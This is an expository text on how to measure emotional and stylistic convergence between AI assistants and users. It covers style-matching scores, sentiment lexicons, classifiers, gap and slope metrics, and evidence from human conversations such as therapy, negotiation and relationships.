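The directional measure works on short messages but needs many of them. If a user negates in two out of five messages, the first percentage is calculated from only two replies. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues excluded any pair of users with fewer than ten replies for either percentage. *Echoes of Power* tried three ways of handling people who used a class too rarely to have a score for it: leaving them out, filling the gap with their group's average, and averaging over the classes that remained. A tester with short conversations would have to pool them, but then similarities that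 existed before the conversation started could be mistaken for adaptation again.

Message length can also produce false convergence. A long message is more likely to contain a quantifier than a short one, so if long messages tend to get long replies, the two will share features even when the replier hasn't adapted their style. Ananthasubramaniam, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities*, controlled for this in 2.3 million Reddit conversations. They predicted each reply's style from the style of the comment it answered, holding constant the length of both, the number of earlier replies and the community. They warn that researchers may overestimate adaptation without such controls.

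Function words also depend more on topic than the quarry example suggests. Chen and colleagues found that users resembled their own assistant more than a random one by 0.055 in conversations about coding, but by only 0.018 in conversations that fit none of their topic categories. They attribute the larger figure to the shared topic. Choosing the random assistants from conversations on the same topic would give a fairer baseline.

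Negations are an especially doubtful sign of style matching. A user who writes "I can't open the file" may get the reply "You don't have permission", and both messages contain a negation because the file won't open. *Echoes of Power* left negations out because they were rare and seemed to carry meaning. In Blevins's English logs, negations were the assistant's highest-scoring class, at 0.213 against an average of 0.068.

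Rare words can mislead in the opposite way when they are absent. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth found that some models seemed to over-converge on quantifiers. The largest of these models underused quantifiers, compared with the human speakers, about equally often whether or not the previous message contained one. Its score was probably high partly because neither side had used any.

Some languages lack one of the word classes. Chinese has no articles, so *Exploring linguistic features and user engagement in Chinese online mental health counseling* averaged LSM over eight classes. The Italian dictionary that Blevins used covers only five of the nine. Italian had the highest average convergence for the assistant, at 0.135 compared with 0.068 for English. The English average would be 0.086 over the same five classes, so part of Italian's lead comes from which classes its dictionary includes.

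Dictionaries also miss some words and misread others. In *Does It Matter What I Say?*, the German dictionary covered an average of 88% of the words in participants' chats, even after the researchers corrected typing errors. Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*, report the criticism that automated counting lacks a human reader's nuanced understanding.

Neither LIWC's emotion lists nor LSM can detect sarcasm. If the student wrote "Great, just how I wanted to spend August", the emotion lists would count "great" as positive. LSM avoids that error because it ignores "great", but it would give a very high score to a reply that mocked the student by copying the sentence almost word for word.

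### Same style, opposite moods

The earlier pair "I am so happy with it" and "I am so angry with it" would get an LSM of 1.00 despite their opposite moods. LSM can also miss a close match in mood, as with "Terrified. Sick." and "I am so scared about it", which share no function words.

Even two measures of style matching can behave differently. Ananthasubramaniam and colleagues also scored how formal each Reddit comment was, and found a correlation of -0.002 between adaptation in function words and adaptation in formality. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because they calculated it across random samples of the same data, which differ only by chance. It is more informative that people matched function words more when they replied quickly, and formality more when they replied slowly. If matching in function words doesn't guarantee matching in formality, there is little reason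 to expect it to indicate matching in mood.

LSM therefore can't replace an emotion measure, but it could help to interpret one. If an assistant's function words and valence both follow the user's, the assistant may be copying the user's writing in general. If only the valence follows, the assistant is more likely to be responding to the user's emotion or to the events that caused it.

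## Measuring the distance between two speakers' emotions turn by turn

The valence and arousal scores for the failed exam were illustrations. Scores for real messages come from an instrument, and its errors affect every comparison between the user and the assistant.

### Scoring a message with a word list

VADER, a widely used word list, gives each word a positive or negative value. It adjusts these values for negation, capitals, punctuation and words such as "very", and adds them up. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) gives the formula that turns the total, s, into a score between -1 and +1:

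s / √(s² + 15)

VADER adds up the values of the words in a message and scales the total to between -1 and 1, so a total of -3 becomes -0.61 and -6 becomes -0.84. Because it adds values instead of averaging them, long messages tend to get extreme scores. Ten mildly positive words worth 1 point each give a score of 0.93, however much neutral text surrounds them. Assistants usually write far more than users do, so part of a gap in VADER scores may be due to length. VADER also measures only valence, meaning how positive or negative the text is.

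Mohammad's lexicon also covers arousal. According to *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026), raters for an earlier version with 20,000 words saw four words at a time and chose the ones that fit a scale best and worst, and these choices determined each word's score. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) scores a whole message by multiplying each word's score by the word's share of the message and adding the results, which gives an average. Averaging removes the advantage of long messages, but it also means that a single strong word, such as "nightmare", barely changes the score of a 40-word message. Some words also have no score. Tee (2026), in *Khaleesiyali at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, found that the lexicon covered 72% of the words in a set of personal essays.

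People agree less about arousal than about valence. *Learning and Evaluating Emotion Lexicons for 91 Languages* (2020) compared two studies in which people had rated the same 1,032 English words. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.95 for valence but only 0.76 for arousal, so it is less certain what the correct arousal score should be.

Word-list scores can also reflect the events a text describes rather than its emotional tone. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) tested VADER on stories that convey an emotion without naming it. VADER scored these stories differently from neutral ones, but the difference came from words for events, such as "died" and "violations". The scores didn't track the emotions. An assistant that calmly explains what happens after a failed exam could therefore get a negative score because of the topic alone.

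For *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (Li, Karampatakis and colleagues, 2025), five experts labelled 400 health forum posts as positive, negative or neutral. On posts from an asthma forum, VADER's F1 score was 0.72 for positive posts, 0.57 for negative ones and 0.25 for neutral ones. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a tool's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The low neutral score is the most worrying for register, since a calm reply is often close to neutral. Language models that had the experts' labelling rules in their prompts matched the majority label on 81% to 89% of posts, compared with 48% to 72% for word lists and older trained models.

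### Trained classifiers and language models

Many emotion classifiers learn from GoEmotions, a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments that people labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". Three to five people labelled each comment, and they all chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of comments, according to Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*. Because a comment often has no single correct label, the researchers compared the whole spread of answers. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), a GoEmotions classifier differed from the human raters by 0.30 on average, and four language models without this training differed by 0.45 to 0.59. The comparison favours the classifier because it had learned from the same collection.

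Such a classifier reports a confidence for each emotion. A confidence of 0.9 for anger means the message very probably expresses anger, not that the anger is intense. *AI with Emotions* (2025) instead obtained valence and arousal by giving each GoEmotions label a position on Russell's circle. The labels distinguish poorly between calm states, perhaps because sleepy people seldom post on Reddit. This method would therefore be coarse for an assistant that stays calm.

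A language model can also rate valence and arousal directly. Inoshita and colleagues had the same four models rate 2,000 English sentences and compared the results with human readers' average ratings. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings correlated with the readers' at 0.67 for valence and 0.34 for arousal, while Qwen3-8B's correlated at 0.49 and 0.19. Yet Qwen3-8B had the smallest average error, because its ratings stayed close to the middle of the scale. A tester who used only average error to choose a model would therefore have picked the one that was worst at telling sentences apart, and its compressed ratings would make every gap between speakers look small.

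All four models were small, and larger ones may do better. The prompt also asked how each sentence makes a reader feel, whereas a test of register should ask what emotion the wording expresses. Despite the weak arousal results, some language models can rate arousal. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of pictures correlated with people's at 0.81 for arousal and 0.89 for valence.

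Prompt design also affects the scores. In *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026) scored essays and lists of feeling words by US service workers. The correlation for arousal was 0.37 when they asked for valence and arousal in separate prompts and 0.29 when they asked for both in one. The model tended to give strong ratings, so they told it to choose the weakest rating that the text supported.

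### The user's own report

Register is a property of wording, so a text score can differ from a user's own report without being wrong. Hryhoryeva and colleagues used the writers' own ratings as their standard. Their final GPT-5-based system's scores correlated with those ratings at 0.67 for valence and 0.55 for arousal. The good arousal result came mostly from writers whose earlier texts and ratings were in the prompt, which suggests that the same words express different levels of arousal in different people.

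Writers and readers disagree about which emotions a text expresses. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to choose the emotions expressed in their own social media posts, then had other people and language models label the same posts. F1 against the writers' choices was 0.32 for readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, 0.28 for readers who differed on at least two of these, and 0.40 for language models. More than half the posts included images, so the figures may differ for plain text.

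In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) had people tag their own moods turn by turn in 200 conversations with language models. Eleven models then tried to predict the tags, with F1 scores of 0.11 to 0.14. The scores rose to 0.23 to 0.28 when a wrong word earned partial credit for being close in valence and arousal, such as "jittery" when the user had chosen "nervous". The low scores are unsurprising because a person's mood may not show in the message.

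Self-reports also cover only the user's side of the conversation. If a tester subtracts the user's reported feeling from a text score for the assistant's reply, the result mixes the difference between the two speakers with the difference between what the user feels and what they write. It is better to score both speakers' messages with the same instrument and check the user's scores against the self-reports.

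### Where the errors fall

Errors in detecting emotion are a bigger problem when they affect some users more than others. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, tested word lists, classifiers and language models on more than a million posts whose authors had tagged their own moods. All three kinds of tool made more errors on men's posts. Similarly, in another dataset, the majority choice of human readers was wrong for 23.4% of men's texts and 18.2% of women's. The measured emotional distance could therefore differ between men and women even if an assistant treated them equally well.

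Models also make more errors when a speaker's emotion changes, which is when correct scores matter most for measuring adaptation. In *When to Call an LLM*, Udayagiri, Chouhan and colleagues (2026) tested a trained classifier and GPT-4o-mini on a standard collection of two-person dialogues. The classifier's F1 score was 0.69 when the emotion stayed the same and 0.46 when it changed. GPT-4o-mini's scores were 0.58 and 0.47.

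Both tools had the five preceding turns as context, which may carry earlier emotion into the new score. The risk is greater when scoring an assistant's reply, because a judge that has just read the user's "This is a nightmare!!" may rate the reply as more alarmed than its wording is, which would look like convergence. Scoring each message alone avoids this and fits the definition of register, but it misses sarcasm that only the context reveals.

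### Gaps and cosine similarity

Once both speakers have scores, the simplest comparison is the register gap. The signed gap is a - u, where a is the assistant's score and u is the user's, and the absolute gap is |a - u|. Version B's valence gaps from the student are 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.3, with a mean of 1.225. Version C's are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.325, and Version A's are all 0. None of these gaps is negative, so the signed and absolute means are equal.

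In arousal, B's gaps are 0.4, 0.1, -0.2 and 0. Their signed mean is 0.075 because B is more excited than the student in the first turn and less agitated in the third, so the gaps partly cancel. Their absolute mean is 0.175, compared with 0.325 for C, so the cheerful assistant (B) is closer to the student in arousal than the steady one (C). A tester should report both means, because the signed mean shows the direction of any bias and the absolute mean shows the average size of the gaps.

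Cosine similarity combines several scores into one. It treats the scores of each message as an arrow and measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. For valence v and arousal r, with 1 for the user and 2 for the assistant, it is

(v1 × v2 + r1 × r2) / (√(v1² + r1²) × √(v2² + r2²))

A result of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and -1 means they point in opposite directions. In the third exchange, the student's scores are (-0.8, 0.9) and C's are (-0.3, 0.3), which gives 0.998. This is almost a perfect match even though C is much calmer, because cosine similarity ignores the length of the arrows. In the first exchange, where C's scores are much closer to the student's, the result is only 0.96.

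Cosine similarity also depends on where zero lies on each scale. If arousal ran from -1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, the third exchange would become (-0.8, 0.8) and (-0.3, -0.4), and the cosine would fall from 0.998 to -0.14 even though the wording is the same. Cosine similarity is therefore a poor choice for valence and arousal unless zero means "neutral" on both scales.

Cosine similarity is better suited to a list of separate emotions, but it still needs a proper baseline. Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, used it to compare companion chatbots with their users on eight emotion scores from a GoEmotions classifier. They found an average similarity of 0.46 and tested whether it was above zero. Because none of the eight scores can be negative, the average was almost certain to be above zero. Comparing users' messages with replies to other users would have given a more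 informative baseline.

### Correlation and the tracking slope

Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together. With ū and ā for the two speakers' averages over the conversation, and Σ for a sum over the exchanges, it is

Σ(u - ū)(a - ā) / √(Σ(u - ū)² × Σ(a - ā)²)

For Version C's valence, the numerator is 0.06. The two sums in the denominator are 0.1875 for the student and 0.02 for C, so the correlation is 0.98. Version A's correlation is 1. Version B has no correlation because its valence never changes, which makes the denominator 0. Software may report this as an error or a missing value, and a tester who then drops such conversations will lose exactly the ones in which the assistant ignored the user's mood.

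Correlation hardly distinguishes A, which echoes the student's panic, from C, which acknowledges it and stays steady. The tracking slope does, because it measures how far the assistant moves for each unit that the user moves:

Σ(u - ū)(a - ā) / Σ(u - ū)²

C's slope is 0.06 divided by 0.1875, or 0.32. If the student's valence falls by 0.5, C's tends to fall by 0.16. A's slope is 1 and B's is 0. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the assistant's spread to the user's, and the spread of C's valence is about a third of the student's.

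An assistant that was always 0.5 more pleasant than the user would have a slope of 1, just like one that matched the user exactly, so the slope should be reported with the gap. B and C both have a slope of 0 in arousal, though one is constantly excited and the other constantly calm.

Four exchanges are too few for a reliable slope, so researchers usually pool many conversations in a mixed-effects regression:

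assistant's score = intercept + slope × user's score + the conversation's own shift + error

The conversation's own shift allows for some conversations being gloomier than others. Suppose one user stays at -0.6 and gets replies at -0.3, while another stays at +0.4 and gets replies at +0.2. Neither assistant is responding to a change in its user's tone, but a line through all the points would have a slope of 0.5. The shift only reduces this problem, but subtracting each user's average from their scores before the regression removes it.

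Fundal and Bizzoni (2026), in *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*, used such a regression on 87 stories that people and language models wrote in alternating turns. To score valence, they converted each turn into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured its position on a line from negative words to positive ones. They then paired each turn with the other writer's previous turn. The slope was 0.23 when the model responded to the person and 0.09 when the person responded to the model. The shared plot could explain some of this relationship, since two writers who describe the same funeral will both use sad words.

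They also calculated a correlation for each story. The correlations averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.39. With only ten pairs of turns in a story, chance alone would produce most or all of that spread, so the figures can't show that some models or writers adapted more than others. A tester should be careful about ranking single conversations for the same reason.

### Delays, changes and spikes

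An assistant might respond to the user's mood one turn late. Dynamic time warping allows for this by stretching the two series, without changing their order, until they fit as well as possible. It fills in a grid with a cell for each pairing of a user message i with a reply j, where

D(i, j) = |u(i) - a(j)| + the smallest of D(i-1, j), D(i, j-1) and D(i-1, j-1)

The last cell contains the total distance. Suppose an assistant starts at 0 and then echoes the student one exchange late, with valences of 0, -0.2, -0.5 and -0.8. Its ordinary gaps add up to 1.0, but its warped distance is only 0.4. The lower figure reflects the echoing, but it also discounts a delay that the student might mind, since the assistant would sound most alarmed just as the student was calming down.

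A distance of 0.4 means little without a control. Chu and colleagues compared real conversations with randomly paired series and found smaller distances in the real ones. As with style matching, a shared topic could explain part of the difference. Shuffling the replies within a conversation would keep its topic and average tone and change only the order of the replies. But four replies have just 24 possible orders, so this control also needs long conversations or many of them. Warping may pair a reply with a message that the user wrote later, so it can't show who followed whom.

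Sign agreement ignores the size of changes and counts how often both speakers move in the same direction. It is the share of exchanges in which

sign(change in u) = sign(change in a)

The student's valence falls, falls again and then rises. A's and C's do the same, so each matches the student on all three changes. B's never changes, so there is nothing to count.

*Closing the Affective Loop* (Pang, Kennington and Kawahara, 2026) used a different version for a social robot, comparing the sign of the user's current score with the sign of the robot's change. In the fourth exchange, the student is still at -0.6 but improving, and A and C also become less negative. This version would count both as failures to match. It therefore rewards a listener for becoming gloomier whenever the user is unhappy, even if the user is starting to feel better.

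Averages can hide how an assistant behaves at the worst moment, so Chu and colleagues also examined the reply after an emotional spike. They took the first user turn in which any emotion scored above 0.5, and calculated

assistant's score in the reply - assistant's average score

They interpreted a positive result as escalation, which goes too far. If we treat the student's third message as a spike, we compare C's valence in the reply, -0.3, with its average of -0.2. C is more negative than usual but still far milder than the student. Only a score above the user's would show that the assistant had raised the intensity.

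A spike in the user's emotion may pass by their next message whatever the assistant says, because extreme scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. In the essays that Hryhoryeva and colleagues studied, a baseline predicted the next change from the writer's last score alone, and its predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.62 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. A drop after a spike is therefore evidence for a good reply only if it is larger than the drop after other replies to similar spikes.

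The table shows the main measures for the failed exam.

| Measure | A valence | B valence | C valence | A arousal | B arousal | C arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed gap | 0 | +1.225 | +0.325 | 0 | +0.075 | -0.325 |
| Mean absolute gap | 0 | 1.225 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.325 |
| Correlation | 1 | undefined | 0.98 | 1 | undefined | undefined |
| Tracking slope | 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
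| Warped distance | 0 | 4.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Sign agreement | 3 of 3 | none to count | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | none to count | none to count |

Version A gets the best possible value on every row, so a tester who treated distance as a fault would choose the assistant that panics with the student. Treating distance as a virtue would favour B in valence. To decide which response is right, the tester must also judge which registers would suit this student at this moment (the target band).

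### What noisy scores do to a slope

Random errors in the user's scores pull the slope toward zero. They make the user seem to move when nothing has happened, and the assistant naturally doesn't respond to those movements. The measured slope is the true slope multiplied by

variance of the real scores / (variance of the real scores + variance of the errors)

If the errors vary as much as the user's real register, every slope halves. A's slope falls to 0.5 and C's to 0.16, so an assistant that echoes panic perfectly could be mistaken for a moderate one.

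When errors are purely random, this fraction is the square of the correlation between the instrument's scores and the real ones. GPT-5.4-mini's correlations of 0.67 for valence and 0.34 for arousal would give fractions of 0.45 and 0.12. An assistant that echoed the user perfectly would then seem to follow their valence fairly well and almost ignore their arousal, entirely because of the judge's errors. The fractions are probably too low, since the human ratings behind them also contain errors. Still, valence and arousal slopes aren't comparable until the tester has corrected both, for example by having people rate a sample of the messages.

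Random errors in the assistant's scores make the slope less certain but don't bias it. Errors that both sides share can bias it upward. For example, if a student writes "nightmare" and the assistant replies "This isn't the nightmare it looks like tonight", a word list that handles negation badly gives both messages the same negative points for that word.

### Replies that acknowledge and then calm

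One score per reply also hides changes in tone within the reply. Version C's third reply starts with "That's a frightening thought to be alone with" and then turns to what the rules say and what the student needs to do that evening. Scoring by hand, we might give the first sentence a valence of -0.7 and an arousal of 0.5, and each of the other two -0.1 and 0.2. The averages are -0.3 and 0.3, as in the original table. Three mildly gloomy sentences would get the same averages, though none would come close to the student's fear.

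Scoring sentence by sentence would distinguish the two replies. C's first sentence is only 0.1 away from the student's valence, and its last is 0.7 away. Pang and colleagues keep a separate score for each word, but errors in a word list affect single-word scores more. For most tests, reporting the gap for the first and last sentences as well as for the whole reply would be enough. The order matters because a reply that gave instructions first and mentioned the fear at the end would have the same average as C but might leave the student more frightened.

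## Evidence from conversations between people

A matching score measures how alike two people sound, but not whether either of them benefited. Researchers have looked for benefits in speed dates, marriages, hostage crises and therapy. In most of this work, they recorded people talking more or less freely and checked whether pairs who matched more also got on better or achieved more. Such a link could arise because matching helps people get on, because people who already get on match more, or because an easy topic produces both. To separate these causes, researchers have to control how one of the speakers behaves, and few have done so.

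### Style matching in dates, couples and groups

Ireland and colleagues transcribed 40 four-minute speed dates between students who didn't know each other. Within a day, both people said whether they wanted to meet again. When language style matching (LSM) was one standard deviation higher, the odds that both said yes were about three times as high. Six of the 18 pairs with above-median LSM were mutually interested (33.3%), compared with two of the other 22 (9.1%). The result therefore depends on eight pairs, and most of it would have disappeared if a few people had answered differently. LSM was almost unrelated to how similar the two people thought they were (a correlation of 0.06), which fits the idea that people don't notice this kind of matching.

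The same researchers collected ten days of instant messages from 86 student couples. Three months later, 77% of the couples with above-median LSM were still together, compared with 54% of the rest. The messages came first, so the break-ups can't have caused the low matching. Existing trouble in the relationship might explain both, although the link held when the researchers controlled for each couple's initial satisfaction.

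One of Ireland's co-authors later joined researchers from several other laboratories to study why matching would predict staying together. They expected couples who matched more to be more committed. That was true in their first set of couples but not in the next four sets. Across all 383 couples, LSM correlated at 0.05 with commitment and 0.10 with satisfaction, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. They didn't count break-ups, so this isn't a direct replication. There was also little variation in LSM to work with, at least in the first set, where it averaged 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.03 over 40 minutes of talk. Still, a strong link between style matching and a good relationship seems unlikely after a null result in this many couples.

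Perhaps matching goes with good outcomes in some conversations and bad outcomes in others, and the two cancel out. Bowen, Winczewski and Collins (2016), in *Language Style Matching in Romantic Partners Conflict and Support Interactions*, recorded 91 couples discussing either a problem in their relationship or one partner's personal worry. When couples discussed a relationship problem, those with higher LSM found each other less responsive, felt less positive emotion and behaved more critically. When they discussed a personal worry, higher LSM went with more positive emotion but not with kinder behaviour.

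Bowen and colleagues suggest that style matching may amplify whatever tone a conversation already has, but the tone could equally produce the matching. If one speaker says "You never listen to me" and the other replies "You never talk to me", they use nearly the same function words, even if neither is adapting to the other. The pooled study gives little support to the idea that matching in a quarrel is a bad sign for the relationship as a whole. Four of its five sets of couples discussed a conflict, and their LSM in those discussions was unrelated to both satisfaction and commitment.

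Matching in groups raises the same problem of cause and effect. Gonzales, Hancock and Pennebaker (2010), in *Language Style Matching as a Predictor of Social Dynamics in Small Groups*, put 324 students into groups of four to six, some in one room and some in an online chat. The groups spent ten minutes getting acquainted, looked up answers to 22 questions in almanacs, and then rated how much they liked their group. Groups whose language style matching (LSM) was one standard deviation higher scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on liking, in both settings. The number of words a group produced predicted liking better, at 0.70, so members of talkative groups probably liked their group more whatever its style.

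In the face-to-face groups, higher LSM also went with more correct answers (0.58 standard deviations per standard deviation of LSM). The online groups showed no reliable link, and the estimate was slightly negative. Gonzales and colleagues attribute this to having to keep switching between the almanac and the keyboard. Whatever the reason, a benefit found in speech may not carry over to typed conversation, which is the kind most assistants have with their users.

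### Negotiations and interrogations

In *Linguistic Style Matching and Negotiation Outcome*, Taylor and Thomas (2008) analysed nine transcripts of hostage negotiations from US police departments. Four were successful, meaning that the crisis ended peacefully through talk. They correlated the police negotiator's word use with the hostage taker's in 18 word classes. These included positive and negative emotion words, so the score mixed style matching with emotional matching. Over whole negotiations, the average correlation was 0.46 in the successful cases and 0.05 in the others.

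The difference is large, but the statistical test treated the 18 word classes as separate cases, when there were only nine negotiations, from crises as different as robberies and domestic disputes. The difference also disappeared when matching was measured from one turn to the next, with averages of 0.05 and 0.04. Matching in the successful negotiations was therefore no closer at each turn, but it was steadier over time, whereas in the failed ones it swung between high and low.

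Who followed whom may have mattered more than the amount of matching. In the successful cases, the hostage takers tended to follow the police in using positive emotion words and talking about the present. In the failed ones, the hostage takers set the style more often, with more negations and more talk about themselves. The paper is inconsistent on negative emotion. Its results show a slight tendency to share negative emotion in the successful cases, but its discussion lists negative emotion among the marks of failure, so it leaves open whether a negotiator should sound as upset as the hostage taker.

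The direction of matching also mattered in police interviews. Richardson, Taylor and colleagues (2014) found in *Language style matching and police interrogation outcomes* that, across 64 interrogations, suspects who confessed had matched the interrogator's style more than suspects who didn't. A suspect who has decided to cooperate might start to talk like the interrogator for that reason alone. A confession is a success for the police but not necessarily for the suspect, so these studies need to specify who a "better outcome" is better for.

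Matching can also accompany failure. In three studies by Ireland and Henderson, negotiators who matched each other more took longer and were less likely to agree. To explain such conflicting findings, Richardson, McCulloch and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The Cooperation Link* that matching helps only when people expect it, as friends do, and that unexpected matching takes effort to make sense of.

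Their first experiment had 40 pairs describe a route to each other on street maps that secretly differed by one street. In half the pairs, the partners took turns leading, and in the other half one person led throughout. Seventeen of the 20 pairs who took turns discovered the difference, but only two of the 20 with a fixed leader did. Those two had an average LSM of 0.78, compared with 0.88 for the 18 pairs who failed, but two pairs are too few to support a general conclusion. Among the pairs who took turns, those who succeeded had higher LSM, but the difference was not reliable.

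In the next, more balanced experiment, eighty pairs negotiated the terms of a job, with instructions either to cooperate or to compete, and with equal or unequal information. Matching was associated with success when pairs with equal information cooperated and when pairs with unequal information competed. Because the experimenters assigned the goals and the information, these conditions probably do affect how matching relates to success. But they didn't assign the matching, so the experiment can't show that matching helped anyone to agree.

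### Counselling

Counselling looks like a better model for an assistant because one speaker has the job of helping the other, but the results conflict. Pérez-Rosas, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *What Makes a Good Counselor?*, found more style matching in the better face-to-face sessions, while Althoff and colleagues (2016) found less in the better sessions of a text-message crisis service.

The two groups defined a good session differently. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues took their sessions from public video sites, where some recordings are demonstrations of good and bad technique. Someone acting as a bad counsellor may talk past the client more than any real counsellor would. In the crisis service, a session was good if the person who had texted in reported feeling better afterwards. A counsellor could do well by one standard and badly by the other. The medium may also matter, as it did for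 the students with their almanacs.

Another explanation is that a counsellor who matched a desperate person's "I" and "was" would give them nothing to move toward. *Exploring Self-Identified Counseling Expertise in Online Support Forums* (Lahnala, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) summarises a further result from the text service. People were more likely to feel better if their messages moved from the past toward the future, from "I" toward other people, and from negative toward positive wording. They were more likely to make these moves if the counsellor had used such language first. The useful convergence would then be the client's toward the counsellor, which LSM can't distinguish from the counsellor's toward the client.

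It is especially doubtful that a helper should copy the other person's pronouns. Ryu, Heisig and colleagues (2023) transcribed 28 psychotherapy sessions for *A natural language processing approach reveals first-person pronoun usage and non-fluency*. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 10.3% of what patients said and 3.3% of what therapists said, so therapists would have had to talk about themselves three times as much to match their patients. But patients rated their working relationship lower when their therapist said "I" more often (a correlation of -0.45), and they returned less to those therapists in a game played for money.

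"We", which sounds warm, had the same negative correlation with the ratings. Ryu and colleagues suggest that therapists may use it more when a relationship is already strained. If so, the word is a sign of existing strain, and the same might be true of "I", because patients who said "I" more often also gave lower ratings. The study covered 28 sessions and included no experiment, so its results are more useful as a warning against copying pronouns than as advice on how many to use.

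Some evidence from therapy favours matching. An article from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy reports that therapists and clients repeated each other's words more from one turn to the next in sessions that outside raters judged high in empathy. But counsellors learn to reflect a client's words back, and a rater who knows this may count the repetition as empathy. In an older study described in the same article, therapists whose patients used many emotion words had better outcomes if they replied with fewer verbs such as "think", "believe" and "know". That result concerns emotion more than style, and it suggests that an analytical reply to an emotional person can be a mistake even when it is calm.

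Lahnala and colleagues also compared how 283 mental health professionals and about 57,000 other users of 77 Reddit forums replied to people who were struggling. The professionals wrote more about "you" and the future, while the other users wrote more about "I" and the past, perhaps because many of them had been through something similar. The other users' replies also contained more emotion words of almost every kind, with joy the closest to an exception.

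One poster described a daily struggle with paranoid thoughts and asked whether they would ever end. A licensed counsellor answered that paranoid thoughts are scared thoughts and asked what the poster could do in those moments to feel safer. The counsellor named the fear without sounding afraid, much as Version C does with the student's panic. The poster liked the suggestion and promised to try it. This is one friendly exchange, though, and while the comparison as a whole shows how professionals write, it doesn't test whether people recover faster when professionals write this way.

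### Losing and regaining step in therapy

Even good therapists are sometimes out of tune with their patients. Researchers call a breakdown in the working relationship a *rupture*. The patient or therapist may turn against the other, for example by complaining, or may withdraw. In a repair, they restore the bond and go back to working together. Patients tend to do better when their therapists handle ruptures well, and are more likely to drop out when their therapists handle them badly.

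*The role of interpersonal coordination dynamics in alliance rupture and repair processes* (Høgenhaug, Kongerslev and Kjaersdam Telléus, 2024) reviewed 17 studies of how patients and therapists interact during ruptures and repairs in their alliance. It concluded that coordination in movement, heart rate and voice can mark where ruptures and repairs occur. Coordination here is about timing and includes more than imitation. For example, a patient and therapist are coordinated if the therapist responds to the patient's headshake with a hand gesture.

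The review doesn't support a rule for written replies, because it concentrated on bodies and voices and its studies used very different methods. It does make a single bad turn seem less serious. If ruptures are a normal part of good therapy, a helper who misjudges the mood once and then recovers may do no worse than one who never misjudges it. An average over the whole conversation would still penalise the first helper.

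### Partners, roommates and friends who share moods

Style matching has been studied more than emotional matching, but emotional matching is more relevant to emotional tone. Researchers have mostly measured emotional matching through people's feelings, facial expressions or self-reports, and seldom through wording alone.

In *Emotional Convergence Between People Over Time* (2003), Cameron Anderson, Dacher Keltner and Oliver John used laboratory tasks to provoke emotions in dating partners and college roommates, and tested them again months later. The pairs' emotional responses had become more similar, and the partner with less power in the relationship had changed more. Pairs who were more similar emotionally were also closer and less likely to split up.

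Because Anderson and colleagues tested the same pairs twice, the growth in similarity can't come simply from people choosing partners who resemble them. Living through the same events could still explain part of it. The benefit is again a correlation, so a happy couple may grow alike because they're happy. And a change that took months doesn't show that two people should sound alike by the fourth message.

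Shared emotion can also accompany an unhappy relationship. Robert Levenson and John Gottman, in *Marital Interaction* (1983), had 30 couples talk about their day and then about a problem in their marriage. Each spouse later watched the recording alone and reported, moment by moment, how good or bad they had felt. Unhappy spouses were more likely to respond to each other's negative feelings with negative feelings of their own, especially when discussing the problem. Their physiological responses, such as heart rate, were also more closely linked. Measures of this link accounted for 60% of the variation in marital satisfaction, though a figure that high from 30 couples would probably shrink in a new sample.

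A tester who rewarded emotional convergence would give these quarrels some of the best scores. But it can also be a bad sign when a partner doesn't react at all. When Levenson and Gottman contacted 19 of the couples again three years later, satisfaction had fallen most where the wives had returned their husbands' negative feelings but the husbands had not returned their wives'. Those husbands may have stopped listening, though 19 couples are too few to be sure. If they had, the same lack of convergence can be patience in one person and withdrawal in another.

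Friends can be very sympathetic and still make each other feel worse. Amanda Rose's *Co-Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys* (2002) introduced the term *co-rumination* for repeatedly going over the same problems with a friend, speculating about them and dwelling on the bad feelings. Rose gave questionnaires to 608 pupils from the third to the ninth grade. Those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships, but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety.

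Depressed pupils might have more problems to talk about, so Rose and two colleagues (2007) followed 813 young people for six months. Co-rumination predicted better friendships among both girls and boys, but a later rise in symptoms only among girls. Symptoms also predicted more co-rumination, so the influence seems to run both ways. A meta-analysis by Spendelow, Simonds and Avery (2017) found a small to moderate link between co-rumination and both depression and anxiety.

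Co-rumination differs from emotional matching, since two friends could go over a problem for hours in calm voices. But it suggests that if an assistant answers every gloomy message with another gloomy one, the tenth reply may do harm that the first didn't. It also gives a reason to distrust users' ratings, because someone who co-ruminates may feel closer to the friend who is helping to keep them miserable.

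### Does a calm listener lower distress?

People who deal with angry members of the public at work often stay quieter than the person they're talking to. Richardson and colleagues mention a study of traffic wardens who didn't match the rising pitch and volume of drivers whose cars had been clamped. The wardens' level voices signalled control. British police training teaches the same technique, called "talking under", as a way to show empathy and calm someone down, though its use in training doesn't show that it works.

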